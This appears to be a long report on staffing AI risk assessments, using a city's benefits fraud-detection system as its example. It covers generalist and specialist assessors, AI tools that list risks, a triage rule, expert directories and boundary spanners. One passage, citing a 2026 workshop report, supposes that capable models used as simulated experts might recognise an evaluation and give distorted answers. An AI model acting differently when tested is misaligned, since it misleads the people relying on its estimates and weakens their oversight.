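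*Beyond Templates* is a proposal for a survey and interviews on how practitioners interpret harm. It reports no findings from them, so it supports the argument without testing it. It also cites a 2024 review by Berman, Goyal and Madaio, who found that researchers often evaluate responsible AI tools for usability and not for whether they achieve their purpose. There may therefore be good evidence that assessors find a form easy to complete, but nobody may know whether it helps them notice harms.

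The second danger is that the assessor has an answer but shouldn't trust it. According to research cited in *Managing Coordination in Multiteam Systems* (De Vries, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2016), people who lack deep experience in a field tend to avoid its difficult problems. The 2016 study itself followed 3,304 people on a leadership development program as they worked through computer simulations in 236 groups of 14. Each group consisted of specialized teams and a central team that coordinated them. Members with broad experience could help the teams work together, but they could also neglect the demanding specialist tasks. Which effect prevailed depended on how closely the central team worked with the others.

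In an assessment, avoidance could look like the Dutch teams' procedural answers to technical questions. Someone with technical knowledge would send such an answer back, but a lone assessor may honestly believe she has answered the question.

Kiss's own work is a computer simulation of this division of labor. Ten simulated managers worked on seven tasks, each with parts from nine fields. Every manager had the same total skill, but specialists had all of it in one field and generalists had it spread evenly over all nine. When the managers couldn't pass tasks to each other, they finished everything only if generalists were present, because specialists got stuck on parts outside their field. Performance was better when specialists and generalists could pass tasks to each other. The simulation favors generalists by assuming that they are slow but eventually succeed in every field. A privacy officer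 who has never studied equality law may get question 8 wrong even after spending nine times as long on it as a specialist would.

Both results suggest a middle option, in which one assessor writes the document and consults specialists on certain questions. *Why some teams emphasize learning more than others* (Bunderson and Sutcliffe, 2002), a separate study of four management teams at a consumer products company, found that people with broad experience helped their teams learn by working across boundaries. The sample is small, but the finding fits the idea that a generalist is most useful when she has specialists to talk to.

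### Whether AI can supply the missing expertise

An assessor who doesn't know equality law can now ask an AI model about it, which might make the middle option unnecessary. The best-known experiment on whether AI can replace a colleague took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) first reported it as a working paper on 776 professionals. The published version covers 791 because it includes 15 people who didn't complete the surveys.

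Participants spent a day developing a product idea for their own business unit. The researchers assigned them at random to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI, and each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know the conditions then rated the proposals:

| Condition | Number | Quality compared with working alone without AI |
|---|---|---|
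| Alone, without AI | 154 people | Baseline |
| Pair, without AI | 115 pairs | +0.24 standard deviations (about 6%) |
| Alone, with AI | 155 people | +0.37 standard deviations (about 10%) |
| Pair, with AI | 126 pairs | +0.39 standard deviations (about 10%) |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Technical staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' ideas were about equally technical. Among people who seldom developed products, those working alone with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations above their baseline, while those in pairs without AI scored almost the same as those working alone without it.

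These results are encouraging for a lone assessor. But an assessment, unlike a product idea, contains claims that can be false. A privacy officer using AI might write a balanced page on discrimination and still give the wrong error rate for one group.

The experiment also found that participants with AI were worse than pairs without it at choosing among their own ideas. Each person or pair produced five ideas and picked one to develop. Participants with AI picked their best idea about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for random picking. Assessors make many such choices, because they have to decide which of many possible harms deserve attention. However, the participants with AI may not have used it to choose, and their final proposals were still better because all five ideas were better to begin with. They were also 9 percentage points less likely than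 the baseline group to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, so AI did not make them overconfident.

The participants used GPT-4 and, in July, GPT-4o, which are very old models as of December 2026. Newer models know far more and make different mistakes, so the sizes of these effects would probably be different with them.

#### AI agents that list risks

More recent work tests AI on risk assessment itself. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) presents a tool for the stage at which people list what could go wrong. The tool starts from a few roles, such as developer, end user and regulator, and uses a language model to identify who else the system being assessed affects. Each role then becomes an AI agent that lists risks and passes them to connected agents. The tool ranks the risks, and one ranking favors those from agents that link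 otherwise separate groups.

In one test, a network of agents with different roles assessed the risks of a companion chatbot. The product manager agent suggested that the chatbot might not fit existing infrastructure. The parent agent suggested that a child might depend on the chatbot so heavily that their social life suffered. On a five-point scale, expert raters scored the network's risks about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from a single model.

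Forty-five human practitioners listed 244 risks in workshops. Only 108 of these, or 44%, matched a risk from any of the AI methods. The other 136 would have been missing from an assessment that relied on AI alone. Zhou and colleagues compared quality only for the matched risks, so the scores don't show whether the AI's other suggestions were any good.

In a second study, 40 young chatbot users in 11 teams brainstormed from a list of risks. Five teams got a list written by the practitioners and six got one written by the AI network. The teams with the AI list found an average of 21.1 risks, and the others found 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later ones. More risks aren't necessarily better ones, and the study covered only 11 teams and one type of system. Still, it suggests that AI can help with the questions an assessor doesn't know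 to ask. For example, an agent in the role of a landlord might well prompt the city's privacy officer to ask what happens to the rent when a payment is six weeks late.

Zhou and colleagues write that organizations should use the tool before involving people, and warn against giving its output to auditors or regulators as a substitute for evidence from those affected.

#### Three sources of estimates

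Listing a risk is easier than judging how likely it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed who could supply estimates of likelihood. The discussion covered catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some risks of losing control of AI. It did not cover bias, but an assessor of any system faces the same choice of sources.

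According to workshop participants, domain experts give the most valid estimates but are scarce, and those who also understand AI are scarcer still. Generalist forecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, can sometimes compete with specialists. Participants doubted whether this holds for highly technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. The remaining option is to use language models as the experts. This is cheap and easy to repeat, and some studies found that the models' estimates correlated highly with those of human experts. Others found that models favored well-documented situations and disagreed with each other. Even estimates that correlate highly with the experts' can all be too low, because correlation only measures whether they rise and fall together.

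Some participants were uneasy about simulated experts, though many also wanted to test them. Jackson and colleagues raise the objection that AI would be judging AI. The models making the estimates have the same kind of architecture as the models they assess, so they could share blind spots. More capable models might also recognize that they are part of an evaluation and give distorted answers. This objection is serious for a frontier developer but matters much less to the city, whose fraud system is probably an older statistical model that has little in common with a chatbot.

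The city has a different problem, which better models won't solve by themselves. Someone still has to test how many honest applicants in each group the system flags, and ask the caseworkers what they have seen. A current model may well explain equality law correctly, but if it makes a mistake about the city's case, the privacy officer is the person least able to notice. Jackson and colleagues add that officials may accept a human expert's judgment more readily than a model's, even when the model is as accurate, and suggest combining the two.

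AI could also help the people in an assessment work together. The agent in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) had its own account in a team's chats and shared documents, and its main purpose was to support coordination. A similar agent could tell the lawyer when the error rates arrive and leave the judgment to her.

### A triage rule

Triage is a short first check that decides how much assessment a system gets. The rule below is a reasoned proposal that follows from the evidence on generalists, teams and AI, and it has three questions:

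- Could the system do serious or lasting harm to anyone?
- Does the list contain any question that the assessor couldn't answer and then defend to a specialist?
- Would specialists need each other's answers before they could give their own?

"Not sure" counts as yes.

| Answers | Who assesses the system |
|---|---|
| No serious harm, and no question beyond the assessor | One assessor |
| Serious harm possible, and specialists need each other's answers | Full team |
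| Any other combination | One assessor plus named specialists |

The last row includes cases where serious harm is possible but the assessor believes she can answer everything. She should still have a specialist check her answers, since her own belief is the weakest part of the evidence. The row also includes systems where the specialists need each other's answers but a misunderstanding would do little harm, so the assessor can pass the answers along. "Named" means that the record shows who answered which question, so a line such as "legal has approved" isn't enough.

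Triage can't lower the minimums that already apply, such as getting the data protection officer's advice on a DPIA or using more than one assessor for a FRAIA, as its guide advises.

#### The city's fraud system and two easier cases

The fraud system goes to a full team. It could delay payments to 880 honest applicants a year, and the privacy officer can't answer the questions on error rates or household hardship. The equality lawyer can't answer question 8 without help from the data team and the caseworkers.

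One assessor is enough for a tool that suggests shorter wording for the city's press releases. A press officer edits every draft, and the drafts contain no personal data or confidential plans. The worst likely result is a clumsy or mistaken sentence that the city has to correct. The privacy officer can assess the tool alone by checking the supplier's terms and confirming that staff use it only for press releases.

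A year later, the benefits office starts using the same tool to shorten letters that tell people why their payments have stopped. If the tool drops the sentence about the appeal deadline, a family could lose its benefit. The new use needs a new triage, which this time calls for one assessor plus named specialists. A benefits lawyer lists what each letter must contain, and a caseworker reads a sample of shortened letters to see whether applicants would understand them. They can work at the same time. Triage should look at each use of a tool and not only at each purchase, because a new use can bring new risks without any change to the software.

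#### What the mistakes cost

Triage can assign too many assessors to a system or too few. If the press-release tool goes to a full team, the city loses staff time and the press office waits longer for something harmless. Specialists who are repeatedly asked to assess harmless tools may also start to skim, even when they are asked to assess the fraud system.

If the fraud system goes to one assessor, the applicants bear most of the cost. Suppose full sessions would add €5,000 of staff time and each wrong flag costs a household €100 in late fees and interest. The 880 wrong flags would then cost applicants €88,000 a year. A team with a 6% chance of preventing that loss would be worth its cost within the first year (€5,000 / €88,000 ≈ 5.7%). For the press-release tool, where a correction might cost €200, even a team certain to prevent the mistake would cost €4,800 more than it saved.

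These amounts are invented, and €100 doesn't measure what discrimination does to someone. But the calculation shows an incentive problem, because the city pays for the team and applicants bear the harm if there isn't one. A department that does its own triage will notice every unnecessary meeting but may never hear about the late rent, so someone outside the department that wants the system should confirm the triage result.

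Only consulting named specialists when the system needs a team is a subtler mistake, because the record would list specialists who had each done their job properly. For example, the data team might calculate the error rates only from applications that the city has checked, and the assessor might forward the rates to the lawyer without mentioning this. The lawyer would then give a sound opinion based on incomplete numbers.

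None of this catches an assessor who answers "no" to the second triage question because she doesn't know what she is missing. Before she answers, she could show her list of questions to someone who works where the system will run, and ask an AI tool to suggest others. The organization can also send a random sample of its one-assessor cases to specialists. If a fifth of those cases needed more people, a sample of ten would include at least one of them 89% of the time. If only one in twenty did, a sample of ten would include none of them 60% of the time, so finding none would not prove that the triage works.

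## Placing the experts and getting them to the right question

The city's fraud system needs a full team, and the city may already employ most of the people on it. Suppose it has a data team, caseworkers and a lawyer who knows equality law. They can't help if the question about discrimination stays in the privacy officer's inbox, or if the lawyer never learns that the data team has counted how many people in each group were wrongly flagged.

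### Having experts and using them

*Coordinating Expertise in Software Development Teams* (Faraj and Sproull, 2000) reports a survey of 69 software teams. Teams that coordinated their expertise well performed better, and the relationship was strong. It remained significant after controlling for other team characteristics, the expertise the teams had to begin with, and their use of formal coordination tools such as schedules and review meetings.

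Their questionnaire covers the three parts of expertise coordination, with four items on knowing where expertise is, three on recognizing the need for it and four on using it. A team can do well on two parts and fail on the third. In the city, perhaps nobody knows that a colleague in the housing department spent ten years on equality cases. The data team might not realize that choosing which groups to compare is partly a legal question. Or everyone might agree that the lawyer should see the results, but she has no time until after the launch.

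*The Influence of Teamwork Quality on Software Team Performance* (Weimar, Nugroho and colleagues, 2017) used the same 11 items in 29 teams from 18 Dutch organizations. Team members rated their own coordination, and both members and outside stakeholders, such as project sponsors, rated the team's performance. Expertise coordination correlated at 0.74 with effectiveness when members rated both, but at 0.52 when stakeholders rated effectiveness. The second figure is more believable, because people who think well of their team tend to rate it highly on everything.

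Even 0.52 probably overstates the effect of expertise coordination by itself. In the Dutch teams, coordination correlated at 0.70 or higher with every other quality measured, including trust and communication. With 29 teams, it is hard to tell whether getting questions to the right person improved the work or teams that got on well did everything better.

Both studies were also cross-sectional, so they measured each team at only one point in time. Good coordination may improve performance, but a team whose project is going well may find it easier to coordinate, and a capable manager could cause both. Ratings from outsiders don't rule out these other explanations. A stronger test would change how some teams find their experts, leave other teams alone, and compare the results.

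Adding expertise can even do harm. *Knowledge Utilization, Coordination, and Team Performance* reports that using specialized knowledge and coordinating well each contributed more to team performance when the other was present. When members could not coordinate, using their knowledge made performance worse. The paper describes a similar risk for teams that coordinate closely on a complicated task but can't use specialized knowledge. For example, an assessment team might meet every week and agree on every answer even though no member has read a discrimination judgment.

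### Knowing who knows what

Transactive memory is psychologists' term for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang and colleagues (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three to recall the procedure and build a radio. People who had trained in a group kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone got new ones.

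The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. The researchers used videotapes to compare several cognitive and social explanations, and concluded that training together had helped mainly by building transactive memory.

The experiment is better evidence of cause than the surveys because the researchers controlled how people trained. But there is a correct way to assemble a radio, and everyone had learned the same task. Members of an assessment team start with different knowledge and may not know what their colleagues' jobs involve. The result is still a reason for the city to keep the same lawyer and data scientist together across assessments if it can.

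*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) provides the best estimate of how much transactive memory matters. It updated a 2010 meta-analysis, nearly doubling its size to 128 studies of 4,943 teams. The correlation with team performance was 0.29 after correction for measurement error (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.35), which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in performance. The 2010 estimate was 0.44, or about 19%, so anyone who still cites it is probably overstating the benefit. The figures are for a category that consists largely, but not entirely, of transactive memory.

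Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found that a shared understanding of the task and the team correlated more strongly with performance, at 0.39. Transactive memory had the stronger association with how well members worked together, at 0.44, though that figure comes from only 14 correlations, which varied widely. For the city, the performance result suggests that knowing whom to call isn't enough. The lawyer and the data scientist can find each other on the first day and still waste a month if one thinks "fraud" includes honest mistakes on forms and the other does not. Question 1 on the city's list, which defines fraud, should therefore go to everyone.

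Mixed teams may also have more trouble building transactive memory. *Transactive memory systems in context* (2019), another meta-analysis, found that it was weaker in teams with more informational diversity (broadly, differences in what members know) and stronger in teams with effective leaders. An assessment team is diverse in this sense by design, so its members probably shouldn't count on learning who knows what as they go. A written list of members' expertise takes little effort to make and is available on the first day.

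### When a protocol is enough

For a familiar question, the team can usually follow a protocol, a fixed instruction on who does what and when. For example, the city could require the data team to report wrong flags and missed fraud for each group and say which applications it tested. It could also require the team to send the results to the equality lawyer, so that nobody has to work out each time whether she needs them.

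Faraj and Xiao (2006), in *Coordination in Fast-Response Organizations*, examined coordination beyond the protocol at a medical trauma center, where mistakes can be catastrophic. They identified two sets of practices. The first manages expertise spread over many people, and includes protocols, knowledge sharing, and "plug-and-play teaming", in which people who may not have worked together can quickly form a team. The second, which they call dialogic coordination, is for novel events. Specialists dispute each other's interpretations, make sense of the situation together, intervene in each other's work, and sometimes break the protocol.

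Suppose the city's data team finds that the system relies heavily on how often an applicant has changed address. The protocol treats this as a technical detail. But a caseworker who hears about it might object that people who have left a violent partner often move several times in a year. She would be intervening in the data team's work and sending the lawyer back to question 3 (which groups does equality law protect?), which everyone thought was finished.

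Faraj and Xiao found that people often contest such interventions, because specialists have different ideas of what counts as knowledge, their reputations are at stake and someone may be blamed. A data scientist who has run a test on thousands of applications may not welcome a correction based on a caseworker's memory of a dozen families. The project leader can make these interventions easier by telling the team at the start that anyone may question an answer outside their field, and that a challenged answer stays open until its author has replied.

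Unlike staff in a trauma room, the city has weeks to discuss a problem, so it seldom needs to break a protocol on the spot. This advantage is partly offset because trauma staff can all see the same patient, while the caseworker may never see a list of the variables in the model. The protocol should therefore require that a short summary of each answer be sent to the whole team, including people who have no formal part in the protocol.

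### Four places to put an expert

How easily the caseworker and the data scientist find each other also depends on where the organization puts them. There are four common arrangements:

| Placement | Access to the expert | Consistency between assessments | Distance from the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | Everyone knows where to ask, but all wait in one queue | High | Large |
| Specialists in product teams | Fast for their own team, poor for others | Low unless the specialists compare answers | Small |
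| Center with a named contact in each unit | Fast for simple questions, slower for those that go to the center | Fairly high | Small for the contact, large for the center |
| Pool on request | Depends on somebody asking and an expert being free | Varies with who answers | Large, and each expert starts afresh |

The ratings are reasoned judgments, since no study has compared all four arrangements on finished AI risk assessments.

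A central team can be a single person. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a Germany-based research project at an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. Before the project, he translated legal requirements into technical language alone, and the results were mainly in his head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. One person's interpretations are likely to be consistent, but the developers were barely involved with them. A central office in a city with thousands of employees should expect the same problem, since it can occur even among ten people.

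Meta did the opposite in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI organization. A specialist inside a product team can hear about a design change when someone first suggests it, possibly months before an assessment form arrives. But two specialists in different teams can interpret the same rule differently without finding out. Their managers may also be the people who want to launch the product, which affects who has the power to stop a system.

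Microsoft described the third arrangement in 2021. Its Office of Responsible AI set company-wide rules, and "champions" in engineering and sales teams helped their colleagues notice problems. A champion doesn't have to be an expert on every subject but does have to recognize when a question needs an expert. An organization that uses this arrangement also has to choose and support its champions.

Under the EU AI Act, the national authorities that enforce it can call on a pool of experts, the Act's scientific panel, and may have to pay for the advice. A pool suits rare skills, such as the microbiology a frontier developer needs to judge whether its model could help with a biological attack. It is weaker at getting experts to the right question, because someone without the expertise has to notice that the work needs it.

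People may also avoid a distant expert they know about. *Expertise and Collaboration in the Geographically Dispersed Organization* argues that managers avoid staffing projects across sites unless a distant expert helps meet a customer's requirements, partly because coordination takes extra work. An assessment often has no customer insisting on the best equality lawyer, so the project leader could easily settle for a procurement lawyer in the same office.

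The city can use different arrangements for different experts. Answering question 6, on what a six-week delay does to a household, requires someone who works with applicants, so the caseworker should stay in the benefits office. Equality law is much the same for a benefits system and a parking system, and inconsistent answers could leave the city defending opposite positions in court. That expertise belongs in the center or, if the city rarely needs it, with an outside lawyer on call. The data team could use one central test method while someone in the benefits office explains what the records mean.

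### Which work to centralize

A field study of 71 software development teams supports splitting the work in this way. It distinguished technical collaboration from design collaboration, which deals with loosely defined problems that have many possible solutions. Decentralizing design work was associated with more successful coordination and less conflict, while technical work benefited from centralization. Both patterns were stronger when the knowledge was tacit, meaning hard to put into words. Neither a strictly centralized nor a largely decentralized approach was better overall.

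In an assessment, listing possible harms resembles design work because there is no complete list to check against, and a caseworker might think of a harm that no lawyer would. Question 7, on what else the city could do about fraud, is similar. Calculating error rates is closer to technical work. If three departments define a wrong flag differently, nobody can compare their results, so one person should set the method. That person could also check that everyone uses the same version of the data.

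Some questions involve both kinds of work. The team should probably discuss widely which differences between groups matter to applicants, and then let the data team measure them in one agreed way. Question 8, on unlawful discrimination, doesn't fit either category well. It requires judgment, but the lawyer's opinion of what the law says should count more than the caseworker's.

The comparison with software has limits. A program that doesn't work often crashes, while a bad assessment can stay on file for years without causing trouble for anyone at the city. Members of a software team also tend to have more training in common than members of an assessment team. In Weimar and colleagues' sample, about 69% of team members had an IT education, and over half were developers. They could presumably recognize a colleague's specialty more easily than a caseworker can recognize a problem with test data.

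Assessment teams also differ from software teams in purpose. A software team succeeds when it delivers the product on time, but an assessment team may do its job best by recommending that the city not use the system. Faster coordination could even be a bad sign if the team reached agreement by leaving out the person most likely to object. The general finding that teams have to find and use their experts very likely carries over to assessments, but the sizes of the effects may not.

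### Turning legal requirements into developers' tasks

The startup project is closer to AI assessment, although it was more about putting legal requirements into practice than judging harm. The company made tools for training and supporting industrial workers. Its products were not high-risk under the AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones were. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos condensed the parts of the Act most relevant to developers into 14 requirements in six groups, including data governance, risk management and human oversight. In earlier work, Jarvers had consulted legal scholars on ambiguous passages, and the company's chief technology officer helped adapt the list.

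In November 2025, eight employees (three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner) spent 90 minutes on it in a workshop. After an introduction, they split into three groups, each with two sets of requirements. They wrote down what the company already did, what the product needed and what they could do next, and placed the ideas on a chart of impact against effort. Afterward, the researchers and the technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan, with tasks in the software the developers already used to organize their work.

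Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed three of the tasks over the next eight weeks:

| Task | Staff time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Install software that logs what the AI does | About 32 hours | Helped with customers' errors, but could not identify individual users, as the Act requires for some high-risk systems |
| Check that users know they are dealing with AI | About 2 hours | The existing design was sufficient, so the work consisted of documenting it |
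| Draw diagrams of the system's architecture | About 8 hours | Covered part of the required documentation, with negligible other benefit according to the developers |

The logging task shows what the developers contributed. They already wanted a tool for finding the causes of errors, and the workshop revealed that it could also meet much of a legal requirement. A governance officer working alone might have asked for a separate system. In the city, the data team might likewise know that the benefits software already records every delayed payment, so the caseworker wouldn't have to search through files.

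But the developers gave low impact ratings to formal risk management, data governance and technical documentation, which they saw mainly as paperwork for auditors. They gave higher ratings to requirements that helped users or themselves. This is understandable, since their job is to make the product work, but it is a reason not to let them choose an assessment's questions. Error rates by group are also tedious to produce and may not help the data team.

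Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that, even after the workshop, someone still has to translate the law for developers. One participant said that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". Because each small group had only part of the list, some of their plans overlapped or did not match. Seven of the eight participants agreed afterward that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources.

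Two participants wrote that they now saw more overlap between governance and a better product. That is encouraging, but the results may be biased, because Jarvers designed the workshop, helped run it and analyzed the results, and the surveys asked his colleagues for their names. An outside facilitator and a supervising researcher reduced this risk without removing it. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much better the result was than what the officer would have produced alone. It is best read as a detailed example of how to hold such a workshop.

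### A directory for the city's questions

The city can put much of this on one page. Its directory lists the nine questions from the assessment list, each with a named expert, a deputy and a time limit for a first reply. The names here are invented.

| Question | Expert | Deputy | First reply, in working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The problem and what counts as fraud | M. Osei, head of benefits | A. Lund, benefits policy officer | 2 |
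| 2. Legality of scoring applicants | J. Keller, benefits and privacy lawyer | C. Duarte, city legal office | 3 |
| 3 and 8. Protected groups and discrimination | R. Haddad, equality lawyer | Outside law firm, named partner | 3 |
| 4 and 5. Wrong flags and missed fraud, overall and by group | T. Lindqvist, data scientist | P. Moreau, city statistician | 2 |
| 6. Effects of a six-week delay | S. Novak, caseworker | D. Adeyemi, caseworker at another office | 2 |
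| 7. Less harmful ways to catch fraud | L. Brandt, fraud investigator | H. Costa, fraud investigator | 2 |
| 9. Whether the harm is acceptable | Accountable official | Deputy named in the decision rights | 5 |

*Overcoming disciplinary divides in scientific collaboration* recommends that research teams keep a similar "expertise matrix" that lists each member's methods so that others know whom to consult. The city's version is organized by question instead, because a colleague asking about wrong flags may not know which method they need.

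Lindqvist should send a first reply within two days, saying whether the question is hers, what data she needs and when she expects to have the full answer. The full answer to question 4 could take months if the city has to check a random sample of unflagged applications, and it is much better to learn this in the first week than on the day the assessment is due.

Short limits matter because the waits add up. Questions 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9 form a chain in which each depends on an earlier answer. If each request sits unread for two weeks, waiting adds ten weeks to the chain. The limits in the directory cap that delay at 14 working days, or just under three weeks.

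Deputies help more than one might expect. If each of the seven experts is away on 10% of working days, and their absences are unrelated, the chance that all seven are available on a given day is only 48% (0.9⁷). If each has a deputy who is away equally often, the chance that every question has someone to answer it rises to 93% (0.99⁷). The figure would be lower in August, when people take their holidays at the same time.

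A deputy must also be able to answer the question. Moreau can probably repeat an error test if Lindqvist has written down the method. But another lawyer from the city's legal office might know nothing about discrimination, so Haddad's deputy works for an outside firm. The city should agree with the firm on its fee and its access to confidential files before the city needs the advice.

Some evidence suggests that a directory won't be enough. *Talk to Me* (2018), a case study of a large scientific software project, tested which parts of people's work were related to the problems they reported. How people communicated was statistically significantly related to all three problems concerning expertise, but knowing who knows what wasn't significantly related to any of them. Frequent face-to-face contact was important for finding and using other people's expertise. This was one project, and its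 survey may have missed effects that were too small to detect. Still, the city should introduce the people in its directory to each other, preferably in person.

They could use the meeting for brief cross-training, which *Overcoming disciplinary divides* also recommends. Lindqvist could show how the system produces a flag, and Novak could go through the file of a family whose payment was late. Novak might find out that she should ask which variables the model uses, even though half an hour is too short for either of them to learn the other's job.

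The project leader should keep the directory current. She should check the names at the start of each assessment and whenever the system changes, and send a trial question to any expert or deputy nobody has contacted for six months. If she can't find an expert for a question, she should leave the space blank, because entering the privacy officer's name would hide the gap. She should then ask the accountable official to pay for outside help.

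## Choosing and supporting the person who links the specialists

The data scientist can find the equality lawyer's name in the city's directory in a minute, but she may not realize that she needs the lawyer, and the lawyer may not understand her when she calls. The boundary spanner is responsible for solving both problems.

In an assessment, the boundary spanner finds the right person for each question, including questions that come up halfway through. She puts one specialist's answer into terms that another can use. She also notices when two answers don't fit together, and asks whoever can fix the mismatch to do so.

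Contradictions are easy to miss because each answer can look fine on its own. Suppose the data team reports that the system catches 120 frauds a year. The fraud investigator, answering question 7 on less harmful methods, reports that letters asking applicants to confirm their income would catch 150. The equality lawyer concludes that the city has a less harmful method that catches more fraud, which would make the system very hard to justify. But the investigator's 150 includes 60 honest mistakes on forms, which the data team doesn't count as fraud. By the data team's definition, the letters would catch only 90.

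Someone who reads all three answers can spot this. She should ask the investigator to recount using the definition from question 1, rather than correct the 150 herself, and then tell the lawyer that the figure has changed.

### Connections on both sides

In some of the early research on this role, Michael Tushman and Thomas Scanlan argued in 1981 that a boundary spanner has to be well connected on both sides, because someone has to pick up outside knowledge and then colleagues have to hear it from a person they listen to. A privacy officer who talks to lawyers every day but has never met a caseworker can learn from the lawyers but can't pass that knowledge on to caseworkers.

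In a separate field study, *Characteristics and External Orientations of Boundary Spanning Individuals*, Tushman and Scanlan (1981) found that the characteristics of boundary spanners depended on their unit's work and on the boundary they crossed. Someone who links lawyers and engineers well may therefore be no help with caseworkers. But the study found that the roles overlapped substantially, so one person may be able to cover several boundaries.

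Specialists need a go-between for some conversations but not all. *External Communication and Project Performance* (1980) compared research and development projects with and without a "gatekeeper", someone who connected the project to the outside world. Gatekeepers provided this connection only for projects with locally oriented tasks, roughly those whose problems and vocabulary are particular to the organization. For tasks that are much the same everywhere, direct outside contact by the project's own members was most effective. In the city, the data scientist can probably discuss test methods with the supplier's engineers on her own. She is more likely to need help reading a caseworker's notes.

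In *Bridging the Boundary*, Ancona and Caldwell (1992) studied how teams use their outside contacts by interviewing 38 managers of new-product teams in high-technology companies and surveying members of 45 other teams. Teams used these contacts to win support from senior managers (ambassador work), coordinate with other groups, and scout generally for information about markets and technology. The kind of contact mattered for performance as well as the amount. Teams that did ambassador work and coordination tended to perform well, while teams that mostly scouted did poorly.

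In an assessment, ambassador work might mean persuading the head of benefits to release a caseworker for two days. Coordination would include agreeing on when the lawyer will get the error rates. Scouting could be reading about other cities' fraud systems. This is useful for a day or two, but it could easily take a month and delay the lawyer's work.

*A Contingency Framework for the Performance Consequences of Team Boundary Management* (Leicht-Deobald, Backmann and colleagues, 2023) combined 85 studies covering 10,848 teams. For contacts within the same organization, which are most of the city's, the correlation with team performance was 0.34 after correction for measurement error, or about 12% of the variation in performance. The results varied widely between studies, and they were stronger when the same people rated both the contacts and the performance, so the true figure may be lower.

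Leicht-Deobald and colleagues also compared contacts handled by team leaders with contacts handled by ordinary members. Leaders did better, contrary to the researchers' expectation, but the difference seemed to come mainly from protecting the team against outside demands. For building links, the predicted correlation was 0.39 for leaders and 0.32 for members, a small gap based on few results. The city's boundary spanner therefore doesn't have to be the project leader, though the leader is probably the better person to handle outside pressure, such as a department's repeated requests for a completion date.

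These studies are about a team's dealings with outsiders, but the specialists in an assessment are partly team members and partly outsiders with other jobs, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

### Different words, meanings and interests

A well-connected person can still pass on an answer that the recipient can't use. *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) describes three increasingly complex boundaries between groups with different knowledge: syntactic, semantic and pragmatic. The city could face all three.

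At the syntactic boundary, people use different words. Suppose the benefits software marks a payment with the code H7. Caseworkers know this means "on hold during a fraud check", but the data team doesn't. Crossing this boundary takes only what Carlile calls transfer, which here could be a glossary that defines H7.

At the semantic boundary, people use the same word to mean different things. A statistician calls an estimate biased if it is off in a consistent direction, while an equality lawyer calls a system biased if it treats a protected group worse without a good reason. If the data team writes that its error rates are "unbiased" because it tested a random sample, the lawyer could take this to mean that the system doesn't discriminate.

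A glossary is much less useful here, since neither of them would look up a word they think they know. Even an entry with both definitions wouldn't tell the data team which comparison the lawyer needs. The boundary spanner has to translate, and a good way to start is to ask the lawyer what result would change her opinion. She might say she needs to know whether honest people in the smaller group get more flags than honest people in the larger one, which the data team can test.

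At the pragmatic boundary, people understand each other but want different things, so a better glossary would clarify their disagreement without resolving it. Suppose the city could make the system flag the 600 most suspicious applications instead of 1,000. It would then catch 90 frauds instead of 120 and wrongly flag 510 honest applicants instead of 880. The caseworkers favor the change. The fraud investigators oppose it because the city judges them by the number of frauds they catch, and the data team doesn't want to repeat three weeks of testing.

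Carlile's earlier *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002) helps explain why this boundary is so hard to cross. He observed the four main functions that create and produce a high-volume product, and described the knowledge in each as "localized, embedded, and invested". People have put years into their way of working, so a change that helps another department can make some of their knowledge less valuable.

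To cross the pragmatic boundary, somebody has to change what they know or do, which is called transformation. Investigators might support reducing the number of flags if the city judged them by the share of checks that find fraud, which the reduction would raise from 12% to 15%. A boundary spanner can find out who would lose from a proposal and suggest a solution like this, but she usually can't order it, so a senior official has to be willing to listen to her.

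### Appointed spanners who never linked anyone

An organization can appoint a "boundary spanner" to link its specialists and still get no linking. *The Emergence of Boundary Spanning Competence in Practice*, by Levina and Vaast, compares two projects from around 1999 and 2000, one at a French insurance company and one in which a consulting firm was building a website for a publisher. Each researcher had observed one of the projects for months, and together they conducted more than 70 interviews. One thought that appointing boundary spanners had only created obstacles, while the other had seen an appointed boundary spanner make the project work.

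The successful case was the insurer, where local sales agents tended to ignore whatever headquarters sent them. The general manager appointed a man the researchers call Dominique to build an internal website for headquarters and the agents. Dominique was a former sales agent who had moved to the IT department. He built the site in six months without consulting the agents, and for the next six months they hardly used it except to report sales.

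He then visited about 40 local teams. The agents still thought of him as one of them, and told him that the site didn't answer their daily questions. He added a page where they could ask headquarters questions, and he and the department heads assigned six people to reply within 24 hours, in two paragraphs or less. The agents began using the page heavily. Dominique already had the title and knew the agents' work, but he became a real link only when he went to see them and changed the site in response.

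On the website project, each company appointed two people to link the specialists, but none of the four did so. The consulting firm's client partner would say that his role was to represent the client's needs, then add that he would always represent his own team's. The publisher's coordinator supplied a strategic plan and a market analysis, but the consultants' managers called them "useless pieces of paper" and didn't pass them on to their staff. The managers also kept the publisher out of their document system because of a firewall problem that the firm had solved on earlier projects.

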